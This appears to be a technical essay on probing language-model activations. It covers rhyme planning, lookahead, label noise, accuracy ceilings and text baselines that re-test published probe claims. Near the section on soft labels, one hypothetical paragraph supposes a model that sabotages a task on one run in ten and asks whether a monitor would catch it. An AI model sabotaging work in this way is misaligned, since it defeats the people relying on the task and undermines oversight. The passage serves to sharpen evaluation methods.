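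Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B each have 32 layers. In both models, when the final prediction was a determiner, such as "the", that word first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average. When the final prediction was a noun, verb or adjective, this happened closer to layer 20.

Some of this difference does not depend on computation about the particular sentence. An early layer that predicts "the" almost everywhere will usually be right when the final prediction is "the". To give lucky early guesses less weight, Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer at which each word reached the top rank for the last time, and they found the same order. To test whether the lens caused the preference for frequent words, they trained a version in which the most frequent token had a thousandth of its usual influence on training. That token still dominated the early layers, so the preference seems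 to come from the activations.

These results concern the next token, but mixing easy and hard tokens also affects lookahead curves. A probe at an early layer can score well on function words alone. If accuracy then rises with depth, the average doesn't show whether the probe has improved on content words or become slightly better at predicting commas.

Function words aren't always easy to predict, however. In Lu's diffusion model, numbers, nouns and verbs settled first, after an average of 3.4 to 4.5 of the 32 steps, and function words and punctuation settled last, after about 4.9. This is probably because function words depend on their neighbours. "Of" is easy to predict right after "because", but much harder from eight tokens away, when the sentence could still take many forms. Words that are easy to predict as the next token may therefore be hard to predict further ahead, so researchers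 should measure predictability at the distance the probe has to cover.

### Rhyme as a test of lookahead

In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the second line must rhyme with the last word of the first, so preparing it early could help the model. Ma and Rui used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 1,200 couplets, removed most of each second line, and had the models complete it. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word from the activations at one position, and tested them on 200. The final word came on average eight tokens after the line break. Probes on ordinary text had failed at that distance, but probes at the line break in couplets did far better.

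This comparison changes both the task and the target. The final word of a couplet is much easier to predict than an arbitrary token eight positions ahead, because the first line narrows it to a small group of rhymes. A table of the words most often rhymed with "fright" would get many cases right without access to the model, so the frequency baseline from ordinary text is too low here.

Ma and Rui's main comparison avoids this problem by using the same couplets and target and varying only the probe's position. If the rhyme were equally easy to predict from anywhere, probes at the line break would do no better than probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the line-break probes did better at every model size, by 0.11 at 1 billion parameters and 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in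 the largest models.

Easy tokens can't explain these gaps, but something other than planning might. Ma and Rui point out that activations at the line break may just contain information about the preceding word, gathered through attention, that the model doesn't use later. They tested this by replacing activations at the line break with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, using five pairs of prompts and 20 samples for each. With all layers replaced, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of samples. No other model did so in more than 7%. When they replaced the activations at the last word of the first line instead, Qwen3-32B switched in 76% of samples and Llama-3.1-70B in 75%.

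Those two models evidently get the rhyme from the rhyme word itself, which stays available to them throughout the second line. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. These heads account for about 90% of the effect of replacing the activations at the line break at the best single layer.

Other interventions have also had mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changed the final rhyme in Qwen-3 models of 8 to 14 billion parameters by amplifying features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that interventions at the line break had no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 lines generated by its open models. The interventions almost completely determined the next token, but their influence disappeared before the line ended. These models were at least a hundred times smaller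 than the one in which researchers had first reported planning at the line break, so the result doesn't rule out planning in larger models.

### Preparation or by-product

Even if a probe predicts later tokens better than any simple baseline, the model may not have prepared for them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position only because it will help later. Under "breadcrumbs", whatever the model computes to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. For example, knowing that a sentence is about the weather helps to predict both the next word and the word five places later.

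To separate preparation from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained models "myopically", so that errors on later tokens couldn't shape the activations at earlier positions. This training doesn't reward a model for preparing for later tokens. On an artificial task that required preparation, ordinary models had a normalised error below 0.1 and myopic ones about 1, close to the 1.26 that comes from always answering zero. On natural language, myopic training did little harm to a model the size of GPT-2, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. It did more harm to a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

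Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that myopic training caused a larger increase in loss, from 2.53 to 3.29, in tiny models trained on children's stories. Preparing for later tokens clearly helped these models, but lookahead probes may be detecting something else. In Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues removed individual features and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. They then checked which features aligned with linear lookahead probes for up to five tokens ahead. Features that mattered mainly for later tokens contributed less to the probes than features that mattered for the next token.

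They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and for ordinary text it probably is. But they trained the probes on a general sample of the Pile, where easy tokens strongly influence what a probe learns. If a model planned only a few words per page, those words would hardly affect the result.

*Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) offers some further support for breadcrumbs. It compares Llama 3.2 1B with a version given extra training to predict the next token from its early layers. Linear probes on the intermediate layers of the retrained version were up to 22 points better at predicting the next token, and they improved by a smaller margin at two and three tokens ahead. The extra training rewarded only next-token prediction, so the improvement further ahead looks like a side effect, although ordinary next-token training doesn't rule out pre-caching.

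Training can also improve lookahead directly. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters either on the next token alone or with an added objective about later positions. Linear probes on held-out web text generally predicted future tokens better from the models with the added objective, though those models were usually somewhat worse at predicting the next token. The probes were tested on the same text for all models, so a different token mix can't explain the difference. But the gain could still come mostly from better predictions of function words, and only results by token class would show whether it does.

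### A predictable word can still be planned

Defenders of lookahead can reasonably object to excluding easy tokens, because a model may have made a word easy to predict by planning for it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into forward planning, in which the model represents a later word in advance, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to that word.

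In one of their examples, Gemma2 9B followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they added a vector for words rhyming with "light" to the activations at the end of the first line, the model instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". A bigram baseline would probably count "light" as an easy token, since it often follows "golden". But the model wrote "golden" because of the intervention, so excluding "light" would remove one of the clearest cases of lookahead in the data.

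Maar and colleagues tested this by taking second lines that a model had written, removing the final word and the whole first line, and having the model fill in the missing word. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, which they estimated from how often words from other families appeared. The preceding words had therefore made the rhyme more likely even with no first line to rhyme with. The subject of the poem could explain some of this, because a first line ending in "rain" may lead to a second line about the weather. A second version of the test is less open to this objection because it holds the first line fixed and changes the rhyme by intervening on the activations.

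A model's choice of function word can also depend on a word it plans to write later. Maar and colleagues also used questions whose answers took either "a" or "an", such as "heart" and "eye". "An" is among the most frequent words in English, so most definitions of an easy token would include it. But if the model writes "an" because it is about to write "eye", the choice of article is evidence of planning.

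This reply shows that easily predicted words shouldn't be excluded as a general rule, but it doesn't make a high overall score evidence of planning. If simple statistics predict a word as well as the probe does, the probe's success is no evidence of planning, even if the model did plan the word. A fairer test would keep such words but give the baseline only the text up to the probe's position. A bigram baseline that uses "golden" to predict "light" relies on a word the model chose after that position. "Light" is hard to predict from the earlier text alone, so a probe that predicts it outperforms the baseline.

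### A design that separates the readings

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that future-token probes usually target a token at a distance the researcher has fixed. In ordinary text, a model rarely has reason to plan the token exactly eight positions ahead, for example. A better target is a word with a particular role, such as a rhyme or the answer to a question, wherever it appears.

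The rhyme family of the second line's last word is too easy a target for a probe, because the first line reveals it. Predicting whether the word will be "night" or "light" after a line ending in "fright" is harder, and a table of rhymes doesn't help if both words are about equally common in the test set. The baseline would be a strong predictor given all the text up to the probe's position. The probe's success is not evidence of planning if it adds nothing to that baseline. Even if it does add something, we still need to test whether the model uses the information.

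An intervention can answer that. The researcher would shift the activations from "night" towards "light" at the probe's position and check both the final word and the words before it, with an equally large shift in an unrelated direction as a control. Where retraining is affordable, a myopic model shows how much of the effect depends on preparation. The three explanations predict different results:

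| Result | Frequent words and phrases | Breadcrumbs | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe beats a baseline that reads the text so far | No | Possible | Possible |
| Shifting the activations changes the later word | No | Possible | Yes |
| The words in between change so as to lead up to it | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Myopic training removes the effect | No effect to remove | No | Yes |

The positive result in the first row isn't guaranteed even when the model plans, because a strong text predictor may predict the same word that the model has planned. The intervention is then the only informative part of the test. If the model samples its words, the same prompt can also end in "night" once and "light" the next time, so the test needs repeated continuations to distinguish a poor probe from a target that no probe could predict.

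## How much accuracy is possible when the target is unstable?

Sampling can change the last word of a couplet even when the activations at the line break are identical. Target stability is how often producing a target again under the same conditions gives the same value. If stability is low, even a perfect probe makes mistakes, and researchers need to know how many before they can judge a real probe.

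### Where instability comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The text so far determines the probabilities but not which token is picked. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether a small model would solve a mathematics problem, but judged a single attempt too unstable to serve as the label. This randomness disappears if the model always takes its most likely token. Ma and Rui generated ordinary text that way, so sampling can't explain why their probes failed eight tokens ahead.

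Some targets are answers that researchers force out of a model partway through its reasoning. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses one forced answer per label. A sampled forced answer varies like any other continuation, and can also differ from the answer the model would have reached by itself. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), answers forced without any reasoning matched the model's most common free answer on 67% of test questions, and on 56% of a newer set. A probe that predicted the forced answers perfectly would match the model's usual free answer on only 67% of those test questions. Repeated sampling wouldn't close that gap, because the forced and free answers are different targets.

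Human labels vary too. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) analysed 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. For the pair "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful", 25 annotators thought the second sentence followed from the first, 26 thought it contradicted the first, and 49 thought neither. The dataset deliberately includes pairs on which people disagree, so this case is not typical. Negation, quantifiers and similar features explained only about 3 to 5% of the variation in disagreement, so it is hard to predict which pairs will divide people most, and finding them generally takes repeated labels.

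Annotators may disagree because they are careless or because they hold different views. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends asking the same annotator twice as well as asking different annotators. Carelessness lowers annotators' agreement with themselves and with each other, while a steady difference of opinion lowers only their agreement with each other. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other in all but one dataset, so some of their disagreement probably came from steady differences of opinion.

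Finally, instruments add noise. A brain scanner records a somewhat different response each time a person sees the same picture, even if the brain reacts the same way.

### The accuracy ceiling

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the label turns out to be *y* when the input is *x*. A predictor has to choose one label for each input, and its chance of being right is the probability of the label it chose. It can't do better than to choose the likeliest label every time. Averaging over inputs gives

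accuracy ceiling = E[ max over *y* of p(y | x) ]

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) expresses the same quantity as an error rate, one minus the probability of the most likely label. Like the R² ceiling, this limits the expected score of any probe on the network's activations, but a probe can do better by luck on a small test set.

If the target is the next token and the model samples from its own probabilities, a probe's expected accuracy can be at most the average probability of the model's top token. A researcher can calculate this limit directly from the model's output. For tokens further ahead, the researcher has to estimate the limit by sampling many continuations.

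Suppose a target has two equally common labels and simple inputs reveal nothing about it, so the floor is 0.5. In dataset A, the input fixes the label in 80% of cases, and the rest are even coin flips. In dataset B, it fixes the label in only 40%. The ceilings are

A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

B: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

| | Ceiling | Headroom | Probe score | Chance-corrected score | Headroom share |
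|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Dataset B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

The chance-corrected score makes the probe look twice as good on A as on B, but the probe covers 85% of the headroom on both. It is also equally accurate on the fixed cases, getting 92.5% of them right in each dataset. On A, the coin flips contribute 0.10 to the raw accuracy, which leaves 0.74 from the 80% of cases that are fixed. On B, they contribute 0.30, which leaves 0.37 from the 40% that are fixed.

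### Why a probe can beat the agreement between annotators

Researchers rarely know p(y | x). They are more likely to know how often two annotators agree, and many treat that rate as the ceiling on accuracy. For instance, the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* is that annotator agreement approximates an upper bound on classifier performance.

For two independent draws from the same distribution, the chance of agreement on an input is the sum of the squared label probabilities. This sum can't exceed the largest probability:

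Σ p(y | x)² ≤ max p(y | x) × Σ p(y | x) = max p(y | x)

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging over inputs shows that the agreement rate is never above the accuracy ceiling. The two are equal only when, for each input, every label that can occur is equally likely. Datasets A and B meet this condition, so their agreement rates equal their ceilings, 0.90 and 0.70. For the pair of sentences about tourist offices, the agreement rate is about 0.37 and the ceiling is 0.49.

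A good predictor can match an annotator's label more often than a second annotator does, because it always gives the most likely label and the second annotator sometimes doesn't. If annotators choose one label 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, a second annotator matches the first 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while the predictor matches 70% of the time.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulated annotators to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Each item was a number *x* from a standard normal distribution, and each annotator independently labelled it 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A logistic regression trained on 1,000 of these labels reached an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.67 against the annotators, who scored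 0.58 against each other. For accuracy, the formula gives an expected agreement of 0.587 between annotators and a ceiling of 0.675 for any predictor, so the regression was close to the best possible. Richie and colleagues point out that one annotator labelling everything twice would produce the same result, so self-agreement isn't a ceiling either. They also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems scoring above the agreement between annotators.

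*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a puzzling result that the same arithmetic can explain. Models did worse than people where the labels were certain but better where they were uncertain. If the more likely of two labels has a probability of 0.6, a model that always picks it scores 0.60. A person whose answers follow the same probabilities as the labels scores 0.52, so the model can score higher without having greater insight.

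### Does 63% agreement cap a preference probe?

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained linear probes to predict which of two responses a person preferred. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, accuracy levelled off at around 60%, with individual results from 57% to 62%. They note that reported agreement between annotators is about 63% and conclude that the probe approaches "the ceiling of human consistency".

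Agreement of 0.63 is compatible with a range of ceilings. Assume that, given the text, both labels are independent draws from the same distribution. For one pair of responses, let *m* be the probability of the likelier choice and *a* the chance that two annotators agree. Then

a = m² + (1 − m)², so m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is the average of *m* over all pairs. Since *m* is at least *a* for every pair, the ceiling is at least 0.63. It equals 0.63 if 26% of the choices are certain and 74% are coin flips, because 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63.

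For a given average agreement, the average *m* is highest when every pair has the same *a*, because *m* rises more and more slowly as *a* increases. The upper end of the ceiling is therefore (1 + √0.26) / 2, or about 0.755, with every choice splitting roughly 75.5 to 24.5.

With a floor of 0.5, a probe at 0.60 covers 0.10 / 0.13 = 77% of the headroom if the ceiling is 0.63, and 0.10 / 0.255 = 39% if the ceiling is 0.755. Agreement alone doesn't show which ceiling is closer to the truth. Collecting ten or more labels for some of the pairs would, because it would help distinguish pairs whose labels split 50/50 from pairs whose labels split 75/25.

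The assumption is doubtful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced the dataset, gives the figure as the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, apparently on about 320 comparisons. Two crowdworkers might agree with each other more often. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group.

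If the two groups have different standards, the upper end of 0.755 no longer holds. Each group could be perfectly consistent and still disagree with the other on 37% of pairs, in which case the accuracy ceiling for predicting the crowdworkers' labels would be 1. The lower end of 0.63 still holds, because a researcher's choice can serve as a prediction of the crowdworker's choice, and the best predictor must do at least as well. With 320 comparisons, though, random error alone makes the 63% agreement rate uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

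The Anthropic paper also contains evidence that the ceiling is higher than 63%. Its preference model, a language model trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, matched those choices more often than the researchers did, and its accuracy was several percentage points higher on the full test set. Galatolo and Beloucif therefore probably understate how far their probes are from the ceiling, but they are right that 60% is compatible with a real preference signal when labels are this noisy.

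The 15-point difference in raw accuracy between the Nectar and HH-RLHF probes doesn't establish which kind of preference the models represent better, because the datasets may have different ceilings. On Nectar, a linear probe on a small Qwen 3 model scored 75.3%, but a larger Qwen 3 model acting as a judge scored 89.9%, so the ceiling is at least about 90%. The probe therefore covers at most 63% of the headroom between chance and the ceiling. The HH-RLHF probe covers between 20% and 77% of its headroom, because its ceiling could be anywhere from 63% to 100%.

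### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

Averaging the share of each item's most common label overestimates the accuracy ceiling when each item has few labels. Suppose three people label an item independently, and each is equally likely to choose either of two labels. All three agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise the majority share is two thirds, so the average share is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75, while the true ceiling is 0.50.

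Inoshita measured how much this matters on GoEmotions, a dataset in which an average of 3.4 people labelled the emotions in each text. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated ceiling was 74.2% using the raw label shares and 60.9% using an estimator that corrects for small samples. A standard classifier was 61.2% accurate. So the classifier is either 13 points below the ceiling or already at it, depending on the estimator.

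Inoshita's estimates of how much of the classifier's error no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%. A value above 100% would mean that the classifier had made fewer errors than the best possible model, which suggests a fault in the estimate. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable.

Researchers can avoid this optimism by splitting each item's labels, using some to choose the most likely answer and the rest to score that choice. For the coin flip, this correctly gives 0.50 on average. The split estimate is too low, however, when the first group of labels picks the wrong answer. For a 70/30 item, the true ceiling is 0.70, but choosing from one label gives an expected score of 0.58, which is the agreement rate. Choosing from the majority of three labels gives 0.61, and from the majority of 11 gives 0.67. Reporting both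 the raw and split estimates gives a range that contains the true ceiling, apart from sampling error.

The ceiling also depends on how the test scores a prediction. Inoshita separates three cases: matching one random annotator, matching the majority vote, and matching the whole distribution of labels. A probe's score should be compared with the ceiling for the same case.

### Noise ceilings in neuroscience

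Neuroscientists have dealt with this problem for longer, because they often compare a model's predictions with noisy recordings. Their noise ceiling is the highest correlation that any model could have with the recordings. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give it for the average of *n* recordings of the same stimuli:

noise ceiling = √( σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₙ² / n) )

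Here σₛ² is the variance of the true response across stimuli and σₙ² is the variance of the noise in one recording. If the noise variance is three times the signal variance, the ceiling is √(1/4) = 0.50 for a single recording and √(1/1.25) = 0.89 for the average of 12 recordings.

The fraction under the square root is the reliability, the correlation between two independent repetitions of the whole measurement. Researchers can estimate it by splitting the recordings into two halves and correlating their averages. Each half's average is noisier than the full average, so they adjust this correlation, *r*, with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r* / (1 + *r*). In the example, the two halves, with six recordings each, correlate at 0.67, and the formula gives 1.33 / 1.67 = 0.80, the reliability of all 12.

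Dividing a score by its noise ceiling is an application of Spearman's correction for attenuation. The full correction estimates how strongly two quantities would correlate if neither measurement contained noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

A model's predictions contain no recording noise, so their reliability is 1. After correcting for noise in the 12-recording average, an observed correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.60 / √0.80 = 0.67. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier warning against the common error of treating the reliability itself as the highest possible correlation. That would give 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 and make the model look better than it is.

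Reliability is, however, exactly the ceiling for R². If repeated values of a numerical target are independent given the input, the correlation between two of them equals the share of variance that the input explains, which is Garg's ceiling. By contrast, agreement between repeated labels gives only a lower limit on the ceiling for accuracy.

Maier and colleagues tested five common ways of estimating noise ceilings on simulated recordings, where they knew the true value. When all repetitions share the same underlying response, most of the methods work well with enough data. When the response differs between repetitions, as it does between people, the estimates are generally too low. The methods treat as noise any response that is reliable within one person but different in another, although a model fitted separately to each person could predict it. A ceiling that is too low makes a model look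 too good, and Maier and colleagues suggest this may explain why published scores often exceed one of the estimates. The 63% agreement figure for HH-RLHF mixes two groups of people and could be too low for the same reason.

When only a lower limit on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the raw score divided by that limit, capped at 1. With a raw correlation of 0.45 and a lower limit of 0.60, the model has captured between 45% and 75% of the achievable correlation.

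The few-label estimates on GoEmotions are wrong in the opposite direction, because a handful of labels makes each item look more predictable than it is. Researchers therefore can't assume that estimated ceilings are always too low or always too high, and have to check the method on simulated data with a similar number of repetitions.

### Noise and missing information

The ceiling can be below 1 even when the target is stable. In Garg's meta-analysis experiment, log S₁ was a fixed number in every example, but its ceiling fell because the input contained less evidence about it.

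Measuring a label's stability can't detect a limit caused by information missing from the network's input. Suppose two people hear a speaker and label the tone as sincere or sarcastic, but the network receives only the transcript. The two people might agree every time, for an agreement of 1.00, even if the transcript fits either tone equally well and the accuracy ceiling is therefore 0.50. The rule that agreement never exceeds the ceiling requires the two labels to be independent given the network's input, and here both labels depend on the speaker's voice, which the network doesn't receive.

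Richie and colleagues simulated annotators who were influenced by a second variable that the model did not receive. The model still scored above the annotators' agreement in many settings, but fell below it once the hidden variable's influence was strong enough. A probe score below human agreement can therefore mean that the network lacks information the annotators had, rather than that its representation is flawed.

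Averaging more recordings or labels reduces noise, such as a scanner's, but variation caused by a missing voice requires adding the voice to the input. Whether variation counts as noise or missing information can depend on what the researcher treats as input. If annotators have consistent but different views, their disagreement is effectively noise for a probe that receives only the text, but adding each annotator's identity to the input would make much of it predictable. In HH-RLHF, the crowdworkers wrote the requests themselves, so some of their choices may depend on wishes they never put into the text.

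### Repeated sampling and soft labels

The most direct way to reduce noise is to produce the target several times and combine the results. A majority vote helps when one label is clearly likelier. If every item splits 70/30, the accuracy ceiling is 0.70 for single labels and 0.92 for the majority of 11 labels. But when both labels are equally likely, the majority label is as random as a single one, so the ceilings for datasets A and B would stay at 0.90 and 0.70 however many labels a researcher collected.

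Soft labels avoid this by using the share of outcomes as the target. Huang and colleagues sampled repeated solutions to each mathematics problem and trained their probe to predict the fraction that were correct. An item that comes out each way half the time then has a target near 0.5, which a probe can predict. If *q* is the true probability of one of two labels and each soft label averages *k* draws, the ceiling for R² is

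Var(q) / (Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)] / k)

For the two example datasets, this gives

| Draws per case | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Ten draws remove most of the noise even from dataset B. They matter most in the test set, because a probe can learn the probabilities from many single draws in training, but a test with single draws can't show how well it learned them. If researchers score the predicted probabilities by cross-entropy instead, they need to subtract the labels' entropy given the input before comparing datasets.

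Critics object that averaging changes the target. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that the usual effort to minimise variation assumes a single true answer. Where people hold different views, a majority vote produces a stable label by discarding the minority's answers.

Suppose a model sabotages a task on one run in ten whenever it receives a certain kind of request. The majority label is "no sabotage" for every request, so the target is almost perfectly stable, and a probe that always outputs "no sabotage" scores nearly 100% against these labels. A soft label of 0.1 records the 10% risk but doesn't identify the runs in which the sabotage happens.

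Repetition can also change what the target measures. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) samples ten answers to each question and trains probes to predict how much the answers differ. The paper states that this target measures the model's consistency with itself, not its correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, so predicting this target accurately would not show that the model represents whether it is right.

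Soft labels work well for claims about what a model is likely to do from a given point, because the activations there can carry information about the probabilities but not about later random draws. For claims about individual outcomes, such as whether a monitor will catch a particular act of sabotage, the target has to remain the single outcome, though repeated sampling can still help estimate the ceiling on probe accuracy.

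## How much of published probe results does the input text explain?

For many well-known probe results, the ceiling is close to 1. A city has one location and a factual statement is either true or false, so the input determines the target for anyone who knows enough. The floor is uncertain. In October 2026, Garg estimated it for four influential claims about language models, using baselines without a language model.

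For the three claims about text, Garg used text baselines, which are predictors trained only on counts of the input text's n-grams, or runs of a few consecutive characters or words. "Oslo" contains the two-character runs "Os", "sl" and "lo". Garg trained linear and nonlinear predictors, chose between them on validation data, and scored the chosen one on the test set. The headroom shares below assume a ceiling of 1, which can only make a positive share too low.

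| Target | Baseline | Probe | Headroom share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places (R², Llama-2 7B / 70B) | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| New York City places (R², 7B / 70B) | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Othello, absolute colours (accuracy, linear) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, relative colours (accuracy, linear) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number statements to translations (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
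| User attributes (accuracy) | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | too little headroom |

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could predict where a place is, or when a person lived, from Llama-2's activations at the last token of the name. They took this as evidence that the model has coherent representations of space and time.

Spelling alone predicts the coordinates of world places with an R² of 0.61, probably because the spelling of a name indicates its language and therefore the rough region. The claim still holds, since the probes close 70 to 77% of the gap between 0.61 and 1. It also holds for places in the United States, where spelling alone scores 0.46 and the probes score 0.80 and 0.86.

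The probes don't clearly outperform the baseline for New York City. The baseline's 95% confidence interval is 0.29 to 0.37, and the 7B model's probe scores below it while the 70B model's falls inside it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, which is enough to locate the places roughly. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the largest model did best and suggested that larger models might form maps of individual cities, but larger models may instead make better use of these clues. In the original study, probes tested on boroughs left out of their training did only slightly better than chance.

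A score below the floor doesn't rule out a map of the city, since the activations may have lost some of the spelling. Conditional probing would test this, but Garg applied it to only one of these four claims, the one about Othello.

For dates, the probe on the 7B model has an R² of 0.79 both for historical figures and for the releases of songs, films and books. The spelling baseline has an R² of 0.60 for the historical figures and 0.16 for the releases, so the headroom shares are 0.46 and 0.75. Part of this difference arises because Gurnee and Tegmark kept all works by one creator on the same side of the train-test split, so a baseline that learns a creator's name in training can't use it in the test.

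### The Othello board

"Emergent World Representations" (2022) reported that probes could read the state of every board square from Othello-GPT's activations. Nonlinear probes had an accuracy of 0.88 to 0.98, and linear probes 0.76 to 0.79. The paper presented these results as evidence that the network had built a model of the game.

Garg's strongest baseline for this claim is the record of disc placement without flips. The activations added nothing to this record in the linear test of absolute colours. A nonlinear predictor using only the record has an accuracy of 0.80, against 0.46 for guessing. Much of that accuracy comes from empty squares, which are easy to predict because nobody has played there. On occupied squares, the predictor scores only 0.64. Across all squares, Garg's linear probe reaches 0.74 and a nonlinear probe reaches 0.89, which closes 45% of the gap between the baseline's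 0.80 and perfect accuracy.

The activations did add something when the target was colour relative to the player about to move. A linear probe for that target reaches 0.99, against a baseline of 0.81. The label "mine" refers to black discs on one turn and white discs on the next, so a network can store ownership in a linear form that a linear probe for absolute colour can't use. The claim that Othello-GPT tracks flips therefore holds, and the low score for absolute colour came from the choice of target.

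### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that a linear direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones, and that a probe trained on one set of statements still works on another. Garg's baseline, which predicts truth from wording alone, scores between 0.45 and 0.56 on seven of their 11 datasets, where guessing gives about 0.50. But it scores 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another and 0.97 on statements that one is smaller. A predictor can do well on these by learning, for example, that a "larger than" statement beginning with "ninety" is usually true. High probe scores within these two datasets therefore provide almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

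The transfer results are much stronger evidence. When Garg trained the baseline on both number datasets and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, while the published probes scored 0.97. When trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the baseline scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99.

Two other transfers went badly for the probes as well:

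| Training data → test data | Baseline | Probe, Llama-2 13B / 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Cities → negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.37 |
| Larger than → smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.55 |

Here the clues reverse between datasets. A first number of "ninety" makes a statement more likely to be true in one and false in the other, so a predictor that relies on it gets everything wrong. The 13B model's probe scored 0.07, so it must have learned something that reverses in nearly the same way. In both successful transfers, the training data included both opposite forms, which made such clues useless and led the probe to rely on something else. The evidence for a truth direction that transfers to new material therefore comes from probes trained on balanced data.

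### Age, gender, education and status

Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation, and concluded that the model forms an internal representation of its user. Their data came from language models role-playing users with a given attribute.

A baseline that uses word and character counts does about as well as the published probes. The baseline and the probe both score 0.98 for age. For the other attributes, with the baseline first, the scores are 0.92 and 0.94 for gender, 0.97 and 0.96 for education, and 0.96 and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. A second set of probes, which the researchers used to steer the model's replies, scores slightly below the baseline on all four attributes. The baseline does equally well when it is given only the user's side of the conversation, so the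 clues are in what the simulated users write.

Garg attributes part of the baseline's success to the style of the model that wrote the conversations, because accuracy falls to between 0.76 and 0.90 when the baseline is trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's. This explanation fits some attributes better than others. For gender, a baseline trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scores only 0.77, so the change of writer lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The drop is five points for age and seven for socioeconomic status.

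Because the writers tried to reveal each attribute, the published accuracies can't show whether the model represents its user. Conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute would be a better test.

### Text baselines in newer studies

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) included text baselines from the start. The probes read a model's activations just before it answers a factual question, and Kazei compared the probes with the strongest of four baselines based on the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty.

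For Qwen3-1.7B, activations improved the prediction of whether the answer would be correct by only 2.4 percentage points, within the noise. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because Kazei took the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines. The result was clearer for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer on questions it failed to answer correctly. Activations added 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, again within the noise. Kazei argues that refusing is the model's own decision, so its activations must contain that decision by the time it starts to write, whereas correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model may not have.

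That can't be the full explanation, because correctness was easier to predict from Llama's activations than from Qwen's. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, Llama's activations added 24.9 points to the text baseline and Qwen's added 4.4. How much the text explains evidently varies between models as well as targets.

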